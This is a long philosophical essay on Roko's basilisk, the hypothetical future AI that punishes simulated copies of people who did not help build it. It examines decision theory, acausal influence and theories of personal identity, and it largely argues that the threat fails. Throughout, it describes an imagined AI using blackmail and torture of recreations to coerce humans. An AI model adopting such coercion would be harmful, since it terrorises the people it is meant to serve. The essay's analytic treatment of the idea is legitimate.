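# Would a Rational AI Punish Recreations of the Dead? Causal Separation, Simulated Copies and Pointless Threats

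## The threatened punishment and the two replies to it

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment from 2010 in which a future artificial intelligence punishes people who foresaw it but did not help create it. A user named Roko posted it on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and AI. It is named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because by Roko's reasoning, just hearing the argument exposed a person to the punishment.

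In one common version, the AI is created long after its targets have died, so it punishes simulations of them. The *original* is the person living now, who chooses whether to help. A *recreation* is a simulated copy of the original that the AI builds after the original's death from records, a scan or inference.

Some people find this frightening, though most who know of it do not. The RationalWiki article *Roko's basilisk*, for years the main public source on the subject, reports a 2016 survey of the LessWrong community. Of 1,606 respondents, 142 said the idea had made them anxious, and another 189 said it had, but only because they worry about everything. The respondents selected themselves, so the figures are a poor measure of how common the fear is.

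People who try to reassure those frightened by this threat tend to give one of two replies. The first is that what happens to a copy cannot affect the original. The second is that a rational AI would not use resources to punish past actions it cannot change.

### What Roko argued

Roko's post, *Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick*, appeared on 23 July 2010. Roko supposed that a "positive singularity", an explosion of machine intelligence that turned out well, had produced a "singleton", a superintelligent AI acting for humanity's good. Roko had in mind coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, for an AI that would pursue human goals while leaving room for moral progress. Such an AI would have a reason to want to be built early, since each day of delay would mean deaths it could have prevented.

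In a passage that the LessWrong wiki quotes, Roko wrote that the singleton "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" (roughly, threats to humanity's survival) and who gave less than all of their disposable income to the cause. Donors who foresaw the punishment would give more, making the good outcome more likely. Roko granted that the punishment was unjust, but thought it was the sort of injustice a utilitarian would commit.

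Roko's targets were people who already took the danger seriously but gave too little, rather than humanity at large, a detail that retellings often omit. Roko guessed that "the least generous half" of them would be punished. People who had ignored the subject would share in the plenty. Those who had thought about this argument were at special risk, because the AI's threat could influence someone able to picture its reasoning.

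The quoted passage also doesn't mention copies, and it reads as though the donors themselves might still be alive in the AI's world. The copies appear in RationalWiki's summary of the post, in which the AI simulates people to predict what they will do, then punishes the simulations to influence the originals. The AI would not need to recreate anyone who is still alive when it arrives, which limits the cases that the reply about copies can address.

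Roko meant all this as an argument against building such an AI, as Bensinger (2015) documents in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*. When a commenter objected that such threats were more likely to bring an angry mob to the gates of Yudkowsky's institute than donations, Roko answered, "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." Roko wanted the institute to replace coherent extrapolated volition with a design that could not use negative incentives against people working to reduce the risk.

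Journalists and wiki editors later reversed this and presented it as a fundraising appeal, a sort of Pascal's wager with an AI in God's place. Bensinger notes that none of them cited an example of anyone using it that way, and attributes the mistake to confusing "P implies Q" with "P, therefore Q". Roko asserted the conditional that if we build this AI, it will punish us. Someone who accepts that could conclude either that we should obey the AI or that we should not build it. Most of Roko's readers on LessWrong drew neither conclusion, because they rejected the conditional.

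Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours and banned the subject from the site. LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015.

### Newcomb's problem and three kinds of decision theory

Whether a *rational* AI would punish anyone depends on what rationality requires, and philosophers disagree about that in a way that matters here. Their common starting point is expected utility. To find the expected utility of an act, list the states the world might be in, multiply the value of the outcome in each state by the probability of that state if one performs the act, and add up the results:

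EU(A) = P(S₁ if A) × U(A and S₁) + P(S₂ if A) × U(A and S₂) + …

A rational agent picks the act with the highest total. The quarrel is over the small word "if".

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already guessed her choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it guessed that she would take that box alone. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time and has now left, and the agent knows all of this.

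| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

According to *causal decision theory*, a rational agent picks the act whose causal effects are best. The agent's choice cannot alter what is in the box, so the probability p that the box is full is the same whatever she does. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Since taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, the causal theorist takes both.

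*Evidential decision theory* holds that a rational agent picks the act that would be the best news about the world. If she learned that she had taken one box, she could be 99% sure that it was full, so taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The evidential theorist therefore takes one box, and with these sums would do so for any predictor more than 50.05% accurate.

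*Policy-based decision theory* is a family of views on which an agent picks the best general rule or decision procedure, even when the resulting act leaves her worse off. It includes Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, the cryptographer Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, and Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory. In functional decision theory, the agent asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best results, given that the predictor has in effect run the same procedure to predict her. If her procedure outputs "one box", the predictor's model of her did too, and the box is very probably full, so she takes one box.

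The functional theorist does the same calculation as the evidential theorist, but for a different reason. An evidential theorist may count any correlation between her act and the state of the world, whereas a functional theorist counts this one because the predictor modelled her to make its guess. The functional theorist would ignore a correlation without such a link.

Neither side has won. Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's problem* quotes Nozick's remark that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split almost evenly over which answer is right. It also cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 39.0% favoured taking two boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

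The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Causal theorists reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, that this unusual problem rewards irrationality, since even an agent who leaves with a million dollars would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. They can accept that it would be sensible to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the prediction, but they deny that taking one box is rational once the prediction has been made.

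Roko's scenario has the same structure, with the AI as the person choosing boxes. The original person is the predictor, who tries to foresee whether the AI will punish and decides whether to help accordingly. By the time the AI exists, she has either helped or not, just as the opaque box is already either full or empty. Punishing uses up resources, much as leaving the transparent box gives up $1,000.

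An AI that follows causal decision theory would not spend resources on the punishment. A policy-based AI might instead consider whether being the kind of AI that punishes would have brought it more help from people who could foresee its reasoning. If so, the link would be an *acausal influence*, a dependence between two agents' choices that exists because the agents reason alike or model each other, although neither choice causes the other. Roko's argument needs such an influence because the AI cannot causally affect events in 2010.

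### Reply A: the copy is separate from the original

The first reply concerns the person who is afraid.

- A1. The recreation is causally separate from the original: nothing that happens to the recreation has any effect on the original.
- A2. What is causally separate from a person cannot harm that person.
- A3. So the original has nothing to fear from the punishment of a recreation.

According to A1, nothing that happens to the recreation affects the original, though the original's life does shape the recreation through whatever records the AI works from. Most of the difficulty lies in A2, even though it looks obvious. A2 treats the original and the recreation as two people, and someone who believes that a good enough copy of her *is* her will not grant that. She may accept A1 and still expect to be punished herself.

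The RationalWiki article makes this dependence explicit in a related version of the reply. It argues that people who do not regard a simulation as themselves have no reason to mind the threat, because they do not feel what the copy feels. This argument depends on whether the copy is the same person as the original, whereas A depends on what can causally affect what. People often make the two arguments together, but someone can accept one without the other.

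A3 also applies only to the original. It doesn't help someone who suspects she might already be a simulation and therefore doubts that "the original" refers to her.

### Reply B: punishing would gain nothing

The second reply concerns the AI.

- B1. Punishment after the fact changes nothing: by the time the AI can punish, the original has already helped or failed to help.
- B2. A rational agent does not pay for nothing.
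- B3. So a rational AI will not punish.

LessWrong commenters raised the older objection in reply to Roko's post. According to the LessWrong wiki, once the AI exists, it will by default regard punishing people for past decisions as "a waste of resources". *Follow-through* means carrying out a threatened punishment after the threat has failed. Suppose it uses some amount c of the AI's resources. If the original helped, there is no failed threat to follow through on. If she did not, punishing uses c without changing the past, so on this reckoning follow-through is always a loss.

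A person who takes both boxes reasons the same way, so B is as secure as causal decision theory, at least when "nothing" in B2 means "no causal effect". An evidential or policy-based theorist can agree that rational agents don't spend resources to gain nothing, yet hold that carrying out the threat gains something. This is partly why Yudkowsky did not rest his case against the basilisk on B alone, although he called it the most blatant obstacle.

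B1 also needs care. Punishment cannot change whether the original helped, but B requires that it change nothing else the AI cares about either. Punishment would still give an AI what it wanted if the AI valued retribution for its own sake, or if it wanted to impress living people who were watching. Neither is much like the AI in Roko's post, which punishes only as a means to saving lives.

B usually comes with the corollary that threatening people who would never have helped is also a waste. A *responsive person* is someone who would help if the punishment were real and would not help otherwise. A threat can benefit the AI only by influencing responsive people. The AI gains nothing from threatening someone who would help or refuse regardless. A commenter on the LessWrong thread *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* states the corollary together with B: "If blackmail doesn't work, then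 no rational agent will attempt it", and no rational agent will follow through without some causal benefit.

Calling this claim a corollary is slightly generous, because it does not depend on B. B is about what to do after a threat has failed, while the corollary is about whether the threat was worth making. Even if B were false and an AI could gain from being the kind that punishes, the gain would have to come from responsive people. If B is true and people know it, no well-informed person is responsive, so the threat achieves nothing.

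### How the two replies fit together

Reply A is that the punishment would not affect the original person, and Reply B is that the punishment would not happen. Either reply could be right even if the other is wrong.

If A is right and B is wrong, the AI punishes recreations but cannot reach the originals. No living person then has reason to fear for herself, but the recreations, if they are conscious, are still victims, and Roko's case against building such an AI still holds. A person might also give in to the threat out of concern for her copy, so A does not settle how she should act. If B is right and A is wrong, a recreation would be the same person who died, and she could expect to wake up in the AI's world, but the AI would have no reason to harm her. Roko's argument would also fail, because the AI he warned against would not do what he feared.

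The replies also apply to different cases. Reply A applies whether the AI is rational, cruel or muddled, provided the target is dead and the AI punishes a copy. It therefore does not help a person who lives to see the AI built. Reply B covers both the living and the dead, but only if the AI is rational in the required sense and has no taste for punishment.

The fear is therefore justified only if both replies fail in the same case, and the chance of that depends on how the possible errors are related. Someone who gives each reply a one-in-five chance of failing should put the chance that both fail at 4% if the failures are unrelated, but at 20% if anything that made one fail would also make the other fail. There is no obvious reason to expect a strong connection, since A depends on claims about causation and personal identity, and B on what an agent gains by punishing.

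However, belief in A has some bearing on the corollary to B. A person is not responsive if she is sure that a copy's fate is not her own and would not act for the copy's sake either. An AI that could predict this would gain nothing by threatening her, even if she were wrong about the copy.

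## What causal separation does and does not show

Reply A relies on the physical fact that nothing an AI does in a later century can hurt a person who is alive today. Believers in the basilisk can accept this. But "causally separate" can describe more than one relation, and people who use the phrase about the basilisk often mean one that does not hold between the recreation and the original.

### Three cases

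Two parties have *two-way separation* when nothing that either does or undergoes affects the other. They have *one-way separation* when the first affects the second but the second never affects the first. If each affects the other, they are not separated.

The two-way case comes from discussions of acausal trade, in which agents who cannot interact try to reach a bargain, each by reasoning about what the other would do. In a simple model from the introductory LessWrong post *Acausal trade*, each agent acts only in its own room. The agents never meet, and none can be sure that the others exist. An agent may still choose to make its own situation worse to improve another's.

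The RationalWiki article *Roko's basilisk* quotes a more vivid example that Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong contributor, gave on Reddit. Tom Carmody of New York daydreams about Egbert, a malevolent AI in another dimension that will torture puppies unless Tom buys the complete works of the science fiction writer Robert Sheckley. Egbert, meanwhile, has chosen to simulate an arbitrary human being, who happens to have imagined an AI exactly like Egbert. Each "knows" of the other only by having imagined someone who happens to match. Egbert cannot find out whether Tom buys the books, because it has only its own simulated Tom to go on, and Tom cannot find out whether Egbert spares the puppies.

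A small change to such a set-up can end the two-way separation. An Alignment Forum post, also titled *Acausal Trade*, considers a person who plays the prisoner's dilemma against her own copy, who is in either the next room or the next universe. (In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray.) Neither player can influence the other's choice in either version, but the players in neighbouring rooms will interact afterwards. The post describes a simple way of breaking acausal trade that works between universes but not between rooms.

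The basilisk's possible targets fall under different cases:

| | Can the person affect the AI? | Can the AI affect the person? |
|---|---|---|
| Tom, with Egbert in another universe | No | No |
| Someone who dies before the AI exists | Yes | No |
| Someone still alive when the AI arrives | Yes | Yes |

### A recreation in our own future

The RationalWiki article treats the basilisk as though it were Egbert. According to the article, the AI and the person it punishes "need have no causal interaction" and exist in possible universes that cannot interact. That is wrong for a recreation in our own future, because the original comes earlier in the same history.

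Her life shapes the recreation through the records the AI works from. The AI punishes the recreation for her conduct, and would have left it alone if she had helped.

She may also affect when the AI arrives, though this link is much weaker. The science fiction writer Charles Stross, whom the RationalWiki article cites, points out that if a superintelligence develops from a simpler AI that repeatedly improves itself, present-day humans will have contributed only very indirectly to its existence. He compares blaming them to "punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother" for failing to foresee her descendants. His point about blame is a good one, but even someone with no influence over the AI's arrival leaves records behind.

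The one exception is a hypothetical case in the RationalWiki article, where an AI deduces a dead person "from first principles", without any trace of her. The copy would match her, but her life would not have caused its features, so it would be much more like Egbert's simulated Tom. The article questions whether this is possible, since the AI would need an enormous amount of data that no longer exists.

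One-way separation makes the threat more workable than Egbert's in one respect, because an AI in our future could look up what the original person did, if the records were good enough, whereas Egbert can only guess what the real Tom did. The original person still has to predict what the AI will do.

It also means that Roko's scenario needs acausal influence only to explain why an AI would adopt a policy of punishing recreations of people who had not helped. If the original person somehow knew for certain that the AI would follow this policy, she could protect her recreation by helping, just as she can avoid a fine by paying her taxes. Causal decision theory would count this effect like any other.

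So the original does affect the recreation, but nothing passes *back* to her, which is some comfort to a frightened person. Any distress she feels today comes from present causes, such as an argument she read and her own imagination, and not from a future machine. The RationalWiki article compares the threat to a voodoo doll, which works only on people who believe in it. That seems right about the distress, but it doesn't settle whether she will undergo anything later.

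### Tomorrow's toothache

Premise A2 was that something causally separate from a person cannot harm her. In the one-way case, the only missing causal link is from the later event back to the earlier person. Reply A must therefore rely on something like the claim that a person has no reason to fear what cannot causally affect her now.

Suppose a dentist tells a woman that her tooth will start to ache badly tomorrow and that nobody can treat it until next week. Tomorrow's pain cannot affect her today, any more than the AI can, but she is right to dread it. If the premise were true that people have no reason to fear what cannot affect them now, nobody would ever have had a reason to fear anything, because what people fear lies in the future and the future never affects the present.

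The woman's tooth is already decaying, which a defender might say connects her present to the pain, but that connection runs forwards, as does the one from the original's life to the recreation. The woman also has reason to dread the pain even though she can do nothing about it, so fear of a toothache isn't sensible only because it sends people to the dentist. And unlike her, the original could do something about the punishment, by helping.

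A better defence is that the toothache will affect the woman when it comes, whereas the punishment will never affect the original. The premise then becomes that a person has no reason to fear for herself from something that will not affect her now *or later*. This is much more plausible, and it handles the toothache correctly. But the ache will affect the woman tomorrow because she will be the person in pain. To know that the punishment will never affect the original, we would already have to know that the recreation is not the original.

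The woman today stands in the same causal relation to her own toothache tomorrow as to one her great-granddaughter will have in ninety years. Both depend on her, since without her there would be no great-granddaughter, and neither can affect her now. Yet she dreads only her own. She might be sorry to learn of her great-granddaughter's pain, but she would not dread it. The shared causal relation cannot explain this difference. The obvious explanation is that she will feel only the first toothache herself.

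We can also hold the causal facts fixed and vary the identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) describes an imaginary Disassembler-Reassembler, which chops a person into small cubes, cells or atoms, stores them, and later puts them back just as they were. According to the article, it is far from obvious that the person would survive this, but quite clear that she would not exist while her atoms were in storage. Suppose somebody will hurt whoever steps out of the machine. Two people could agree on every causal detail, including that her body supplies the atoms and that no pain travels back to her, and still disagree about whether she should be afraid, because they disagree about whether the person who steps out is her.

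Two-way separation might give Reply A more support. Nothing in the real Tom's life would have influenced Egbert's simulated Tom, so if Egbert hurt the simulation, it would not be hurting Tom on any view that requires a person's later stages to develop from earlier ones. But according to the RationalWiki article, Yudkowsky counts copies of a person in other branches of quantum mechanics' "many worlds" as that same person, even though she cannot interact with them. A reader who agrees could still fear being hurt herself, however complete the separation, so causal separation is at most evidence that the copy is someone else.

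### Fear, concern and reputation

Someone who says she is afraid of what the AI will do to her copy may expect to go through it herself. She may instead be troubled that somebody will go through it, or that a powerful future mind will condemn how she lived. Only the first is fear for herself, and people anxious about the basilisk may not have distinguished it from the other two.

Causal separation doesn't prevent one person from caring about another. Egbert, after all, threatens the puppies and leaves Tom alone. The LessWrong wiki's article *Acausal trade* considers the objection that an agent cannot care about beings it will never interact with and whose existence is uncertain, and replies that such caring is quite common. People leave money to charities that will spend it on strangers after the donors are dead. The original could likewise care about the recreation while being certain that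 it was someone else.

But this concern does not support the same choice as fear for oneself. Suppose the AI would punish recreations of a thousand people who refused to help, and that each person's help makes the AI slightly more likely to exist. If one of the thousand gives in, she spares her own recreation but makes the punishment of the other 999 slightly more likely. She may accept that if she fears for herself, but if she is concerned for the victims, she has little reason to put her own recreation above the rest and may do better to oppose the project. Helping could be the better choice if the AI, like Roko's, would also save a great many lives, but those lives would then be her main reason to help, and the threat to her recreation would add very little.

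She might still feel responsible for the recreation's suffering, since her choice would be one of its causes. But the AI would be in the wrong, because it could decline to punish.

An AI could condemn someone without recreating her, for example by recording in a database that she ought to have given more. If the verdict is what troubles her, a recreation adds nothing to it. She might also question the verdict's worth, since the judge would enforce it in a way that Roko admitted was unjust. Still, many people care what posterity will think of them, and do not consider this irrational merely because they will not be there to hear it.

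### What can be bad for the dead

Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about whether events after a person's death can be bad for her. Epicurus held around 300 BC that death is nothing to us, because it is absent while we exist and we no longer exist once it comes.

The Roman poet Lucretius gives the Epicurean argument in *De Rerum Natura*. He says that we felt no distress when the armies of Carthage went to war before our birth, and that we will feel none at anything that happens after our death, even if the earth should mingle with the sea. For someone to suffer in the future, he writes in William Ellery Leonard's 1916 translation, "the man to whom the bane can happen must himself be there" when it comes.

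The Epicurean argument comforts the original only if she is gone for good, because if the recreation *is* her, she will be there when it is punished.

Lucretius saw the difficulty and discussed a case close to the recreation. Suppose that after our death time reassembled the matter of our bodies as it is now and brought us back to life. He wrote that even this would not concern us once "the self-succession of our sense" had broken. He argued that past time is so vast, and matter moves in so many ways, that our atoms have probably been in their present order before, yet we neither remember those earlier selves nor grieve over what happened to them. Leonard's "self-succession" translates the Latin *repetentia nostri*, which the Dickinson College Commentaries explain as the recollection of our earlier selves. The commentary also treats the rebuilding as an impossible condition that Lucretius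 grants only for the sake of argument.

Lucretius's rebuilt man has the original atoms, which a simulation would lack. But he would not remember the original's life, just as we do not remember any previous arrangement of our atoms, whereas a recreation that worked as intended would seem to remember it. A frightened reader could therefore agree with Lucretius about forgotten selves but deny that his point applies to a copy that remembers. Lucretius could answer that a "pause of life" alone ends a person, whatever her successor seems to remember, but that claim about identity needs its own argument.

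If the recreation is someone else and the original is gone for good, could the punishment still be bad for the original? The *posthumous harm thesis*, a term from an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death*, is that events after a person has died can still harm her. Thomas Nagel prepared the ground for it in "Death" (1970) by arguing that a misfortune need not be an experience. If a man's friends ridicule and betray him behind his back, that is bad for him even if he never learns of it and they always treat him politely to his face.

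The man in that example is still alive. George Pitcher's "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984) considers the harder case of victims who have already died. Pitcher agreed that a corpse is only dust, and that "dust cannot be wronged", but argued that the victim of a posthumous harm is the person as they were when alive. He gave the example of the world being destroyed during the presidency after Ronald Reagan's. It would then be true during Reagan's own term that he was the second-to-last president. The later event would make that description of him true without affecting him back in time. In the same way, if vandals burn a dead scholar's only manuscript, they make it true that she spent her life on work that would come to nothing.

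Joel Feinberg adopted a similar account in *Harm to Others*, also from 1984. He held that to harm someone is to set back her interests, and that some of a person's interests concern what happens after she dies.

An Epicurean will find this unconvincing, because on Pitcher's account the scholar was already unfortunate decades before the fire, on days when she was cheerful and her work was going well, and the misfortune made no difference to how any of those days went. Philosophers still disagree about whether that counts as harm.

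If Pitcher and Feinberg are right, A2 fails for a second reason, since an event with no effect on a person could still be bad for her. The original might have strongly wanted nobody to suffer in her likeness, or people to remember her kindly, and the AI would defeat those wishes. But this harm is very different from the one frightened readers have in mind, above all because she will never experience it. Its size depends on what she cared about while she was alive, and does not grow with what the recreation feels. If she never cared about a distant machine's opinion of her, that opinion cannot harm her in this way. She may reasonably hope to avoid such a harm, as she may hope that her executors will follow her will, but she has no reason to dread it as she would dread pain.

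### The repaired reply

Reply A can do without the claim about causal separation. A better version runs:

- R1. Only the recreation undergoes the punishment, since the original has died.
- R2. A person has reason to fear for herself only what she will herself undergo.
- R3. The recreation is not the original.
- R4. So the punishment gives the original no reason to fear for herself.

R2 gives the right answer about toothaches. It also allows for concern about the recreation and about posthumous harm, because neither concern is fear for oneself. R1 excludes anyone still alive when the AI arrives, as Reply A already did.

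Nearly everything now depends on R3, which may have to be a little stronger than it looks. Some philosophers, most famously Derek Parfit, think that a person could reasonably have the same concern for someone not strictly identical to her as she has for her own future. R3 would then have to rule out the relation that justifies this concern, as well as identity.

The repair makes the argument valid, but its reassurance is less certain because it now depends on R3. Almost nobody doubts that the future cannot affect the past, but R3 is easier to doubt. People who think we are human animals can easily accept it, since a simulation is not the same animal as anyone, but it is much harder to accept for people who think a person lasts as long as her memories and character do. Someone who is 80% confident of R3 should be only about 80% confident that, if the AI did punish her recreation, she would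 not be the one punished.

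## Whether a recreation of you would be you

The repaired version of Reply A depends on R3, the premise that the recreation is not the original. R3 is a claim about personal identity, and philosophers have never settled on a theory of personal identity. They do agree that being exactly alike (*qualitative identity*) is different from being one and the same thing (*numerical identity*), a distinction that arguments about the basilisk tend to blur. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, illustrates it with billiard balls. Two white balls may be exactly alike, but they are still two balls. If somebody paints one of them red, it looks different, but it is still the same ball.

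People who worry about their own future care about numerical identity, which is whether a future person will be them. A woman may expect marriage to make her a different person, but she still expects to be alive afterward. A perfect recreation would be exactly like the original person at some moment, but that similarity doesn't settle whether it would be her.

### Four views of what makes a later person you

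John Locke's suggestion that memory makes someone the same person over time can't be quite right, because most people have forgotten getting dressed on most mornings, yet they were still the ones who did it. Parfit repairs the idea with two relations. *Psychological connectedness* consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or continuing to have a belief or desire. It is strong if there are at least half as many direct links from one day to the next as in nearly every actual person's life. *Psychological continuity* is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. A woman of sixty may have few direct links to herself at twenty, but she is strongly connected to herself yesterday, when she was strongly connected to herself the day before, and so on back to twenty.

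On the psychological view, a later person is you if a chain of psychological connections joins the two of you, has the right kind of cause and has not branched. A recreation with the original's memories, character and intentions might meet these conditions. If it did, the original would have the same kind of reason to fear its pain as to fear a toothache she will have tomorrow.

Other philosophers think that a person lasts only as long as her body does, or as long as enough of her brain survives to be the brain of a living person. A closely related view is that each of us is a human animal. If any of these views is right, the original person ends with her body, and a simulation that runs centuries later is someone else, whatever it seems to remember, so its pain gives her no reason to fear for herself. Parfit mentions Christians who insist on burial because they believe that even God could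 make only a replica of someone whose ashes had been scattered.

On the further-fact view, identity consists in something beyond the body and the chain of memories, usually a soul. Roderick Chisholm, whom Parfit quotes, insisted that the question "Will I be that person?" has a definite answer even when all our normal criteria break down. This view offers a frightened reader some comfort, because a machine that copies information has no obvious way to transfer a soul. But nobody could check whether it had, because the recreation would sincerely claim to be her either way.

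The *pattern view* is common on LessWrong. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, which is hostile to the view, describes it as the belief that a mind is a pattern of information in physical matter, and that the same pattern running elsewhere would be a person who feels she is you. Many materialists would accept that much. According to the article, Yudkowsky also holds that another running instance of you is *you*, rather than a sort of instant twin, because nothing marks any one instance as the original. The article traces the idea to the Extropians mailing list of the 1990s, whose members discussed what would happen to identity if minds could be duplicated.

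Someone who holds the pattern view should regard a faithful recreation's pain as her own, even if the AI runs several recreations at once. According to the article, many of the people badly affected by the basilisk seem to think of themselves this way.

### The teletransporter and the branch line

Parfit tests these views on an imaginary machine. A traveller steps into a cubicle on Earth and presses a button. A scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell, then sends the record by radio to Mars, where another machine builds an exact copy out of new matter. The man who wakes up there remembers pressing the button and has the same cut on his lip from that morning's shave. The traveller has died on the bodily view, but on the psychological view he has reached Mars, provided that a radio signal is an acceptable way to preserve psychological continuity.

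Later the operators install a new scanner, which doesn't destroy the traveller's brain and body but damages his heart. He learns that he will die within days. Over an intercom he talks to his replica on Mars, who promises to look after his family and finish his book. Parfit calls this the *Branch-Line Case*. Here it seems clear that the replica is someone else, because when the man on Earth pinches himself, the man on Mars feels nothing.

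A living person could apply the same test to a simulation of herself, but the original in the basilisk scenario is usually dead by the time the recreation exists, so cannot apply it. The test may also be inconclusive, because one person can apparently have an experience in one stream of consciousness without noticing it in another. Surgeons have treated some patients by disconnecting the two hemispheres of the brain, and in experiments these patients seem to have two streams of consciousness, each unaware of the other. Parfit imagines being able to divide his mind at will. During a physics exam, he divides it for ten minutes to try two calculations, then reunites it. In each stream he is unaware of the other calculation, yet it is natural to say that he did both.

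Parfit concludes that even the dying man on the branch line has almost everything that matters in survival. He admits that this is hard to believe. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare test it with a scientist who scans you in your sleep at midnight and has a replica ready by three. She kills you at eight, while you are still asleep, and the replica gets up at nine. Parfit should say that nothing has been lost, but the story seems horrible. The notes suggest he could reply that you would not greatly care if you had known the whole arrangement beforehand, and that better-informed judgements deserve more trust. This reply will mostly persuade people who already lean towards his view.

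Parfit compares cases in which the copy appears only after the original's death to taking certain sleeping pills, which erase the memory of the last half hour before sleep. A person who takes one is on a branch line during that half hour, since whoever wakes up in the morning will remember nothing of it, but nobody thinks the pill kills her.

But the length of the branch matters. Parfit thinks that an overlap of ten minutes is trivial, but that a replica who split off forty years ago and has led his own life since would be a poor substitute for survival. By the same reasoning, if the AI's records of a woman stopped when she was thirty, the recreation would continue her life from that age, and at seventy she would have much less reason to regard its future as hers. *Fission, sameness, and survival* makes the more basic objection that letting Parfit's relation run across branches at all leaves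 him with a trilemma, and that one way out is to concede that his relation does not capture what we ordinarily mean by survival.

### If you divide

Parfit's best-known argument uses a different operation. He imagines that he is an identical triplet whose body is fatally injured, as are his two brothers' brains. Surgeons divide his brain and transplant half into each brother's body. Both people who wake up seem to remember his life and believe they are him.

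People have survived with only one working hemisphere, so he would presumably survive if just one of the transplants succeeded. "How could a double success be a failure?" Parfit asks. But he cannot be both people, who might live at opposite ends of the Earth and one day play tennis without recognising each other. Nor does anything make him one rather than the other. He concludes that the best description is that he is neither, and that this hardly matters, because his relation to each contains everything that would have counted as survival if the other transplant had failed. He writes this as a formula:

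PI = R + U

Personal identity (PI) combines R, which is psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause, with U, which is R holding between a person and only one future person. U depends on what happens to somebody else, so it cannot plausibly make the difference between something as good as survival and something as bad as death. Most of what matters must therefore lie in R.

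The same kind of problem arises for the basilisk. Suppose that, on the psychological view, a single recreation run from a perfect scan is the original person. If the AI runs two, neither is the original person, and R3 becomes true. But she could hardly find it reassuring that the AI would hurt two people instead of one. So Reply A needs the stronger form of R3, which rules out any relation that would justify her fearing the copy's pain as her own.

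David Lewis tried to keep identity central by proposing, as Parfit reports, that two people had shared a single body all along and that each had his own future after the division. This doesn't help the frightened reader, since each of the two would still have a future to fear.

On Parfit's view, having a replica is about as good or as bad as ordinary survival, but this doesn't settle whether she should dread what happens to a good enough copy. She could conclude that she should fear the copy's pain, or that she never had a special reason to fear her own. Parfit calls the second conclusion the Extreme Claim. He says he knows of no argument that refutes it, and none that refutes the more moderate claim that relation R does give us a special reason for such fear.

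Few people could live by the Extreme Claim. Parfit said he would still be greatly distressed to learn that he would later be in great pain. He also expected to fear pressing the green button, much as he feared looking down from the top of a skyscraper even though he knew he was safe.

### Williams's second telling

Williams's *The Self and the Future* (1970) describes one experiment in two ways. In the first, a machine exchanges the contents of A's and B's brains, so that each body ends up with the other person's memories and character. One of the resulting people will then receive $100,000 and the other will be hurt. Before the exchange, A and B each choose on selfish grounds which body should get the money. Suppose A chooses B's body, and the money goes there. The person in that body afterwards remembers making the choice and congratulates himself on it. A and B seem to have changed bodies,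 and each would have been wise to choose the body that would have his memories.

In the second telling, someone who has you in his power says that you will be in pain tomorrow, and you are frightened. He adds that by then you will have forgotten his warning and everything else you now remember, and will have false memories that match another living person's past. This doesn't comfort you. Williams argues that physical pain barely depends on character or beliefs, so your fear seems to persist through all of the changes. Yet this is just A's half of the exchange, described to A. Williams admitted that he was unsure which choice would be wise, and leaned rather shakily towards the view that a person goes where the body goes.

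Williams's argument supports the claim that losing her memories would not save the original from pain in her own body. It does not establish the stronger claim that she should fear only what happens to that body, which would mean she had nothing to fear from a simulation. Someone could accept the weaker claim and still think that memories and character are enough for her to survive when no body is left. Parfit considers a view of this kind, on which either physical or psychological continuity is enough, and finds it coherent but open to serious objections.

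In one of those objections, Parfit imagines a series of operations in which surgeons replace more and more of his cells with cells like Greta Garbo's. With no cells replaced, he wakes up as himself, and with all of them replaced, the person who wakes is a replica of Garbo with nothing of his body or mind. He finds it very hard to believe that replacing a few more cells somewhere in between could make the difference between life and death. He concludes that in the middle cases the question "Will it be me?" is *empty*, because someone who knew which cells and memories would survive would already know everything about the outcome. He compares it to asking whether a club that lapsed and restarted years later with the same name and rules is the same club.

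Williams had already considered the idea that such cases might be undecidable, and thought it left the person concerned with no fitting way to feel about the future pain. She cannot expect the pain, because that would treat it as hers, but she cannot dismiss it either, and she cannot expect an in-between sort of pain. Parfit can fairly answer that borderline cases may exist even if she finds them hard to imagine.

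Williams noticed that memory seemed decisive when he described the case in the third person, but the body seemed decisive when he described it in the first person. Much of the later discussion has been about what to make of this difference, according to *Williams on the Self and the Future* (Ninan, 2021). The difference is a reason to distrust vivid imaginings of the punishment. A frightened reader can easily imagine the punishment from the inside, because the recreation would share her name and memories. But that doesn't show it will happen to her, since she can also imagine the experiences of a character in a novel from the inside.

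### What kind of cause identity needs

The psychological view requires the right kind of cause, so causal connection does matter to identity here. The relevant causal links run forward from the original to the recreation, since those are the links that could make the recreation her. Defenders of Reply A therefore have reason to look for gaps in them.

Memory shows why a cause matters. Parfit imagines being knocked unconscious in a climbing accident. His companion, who shouted something just before the fall, later tells him what it was. Years afterwards, Parfit seems to remember hearing the shout. Although he did hear it, his apparent memory isn't a real one, because it comes from what his companion told him.

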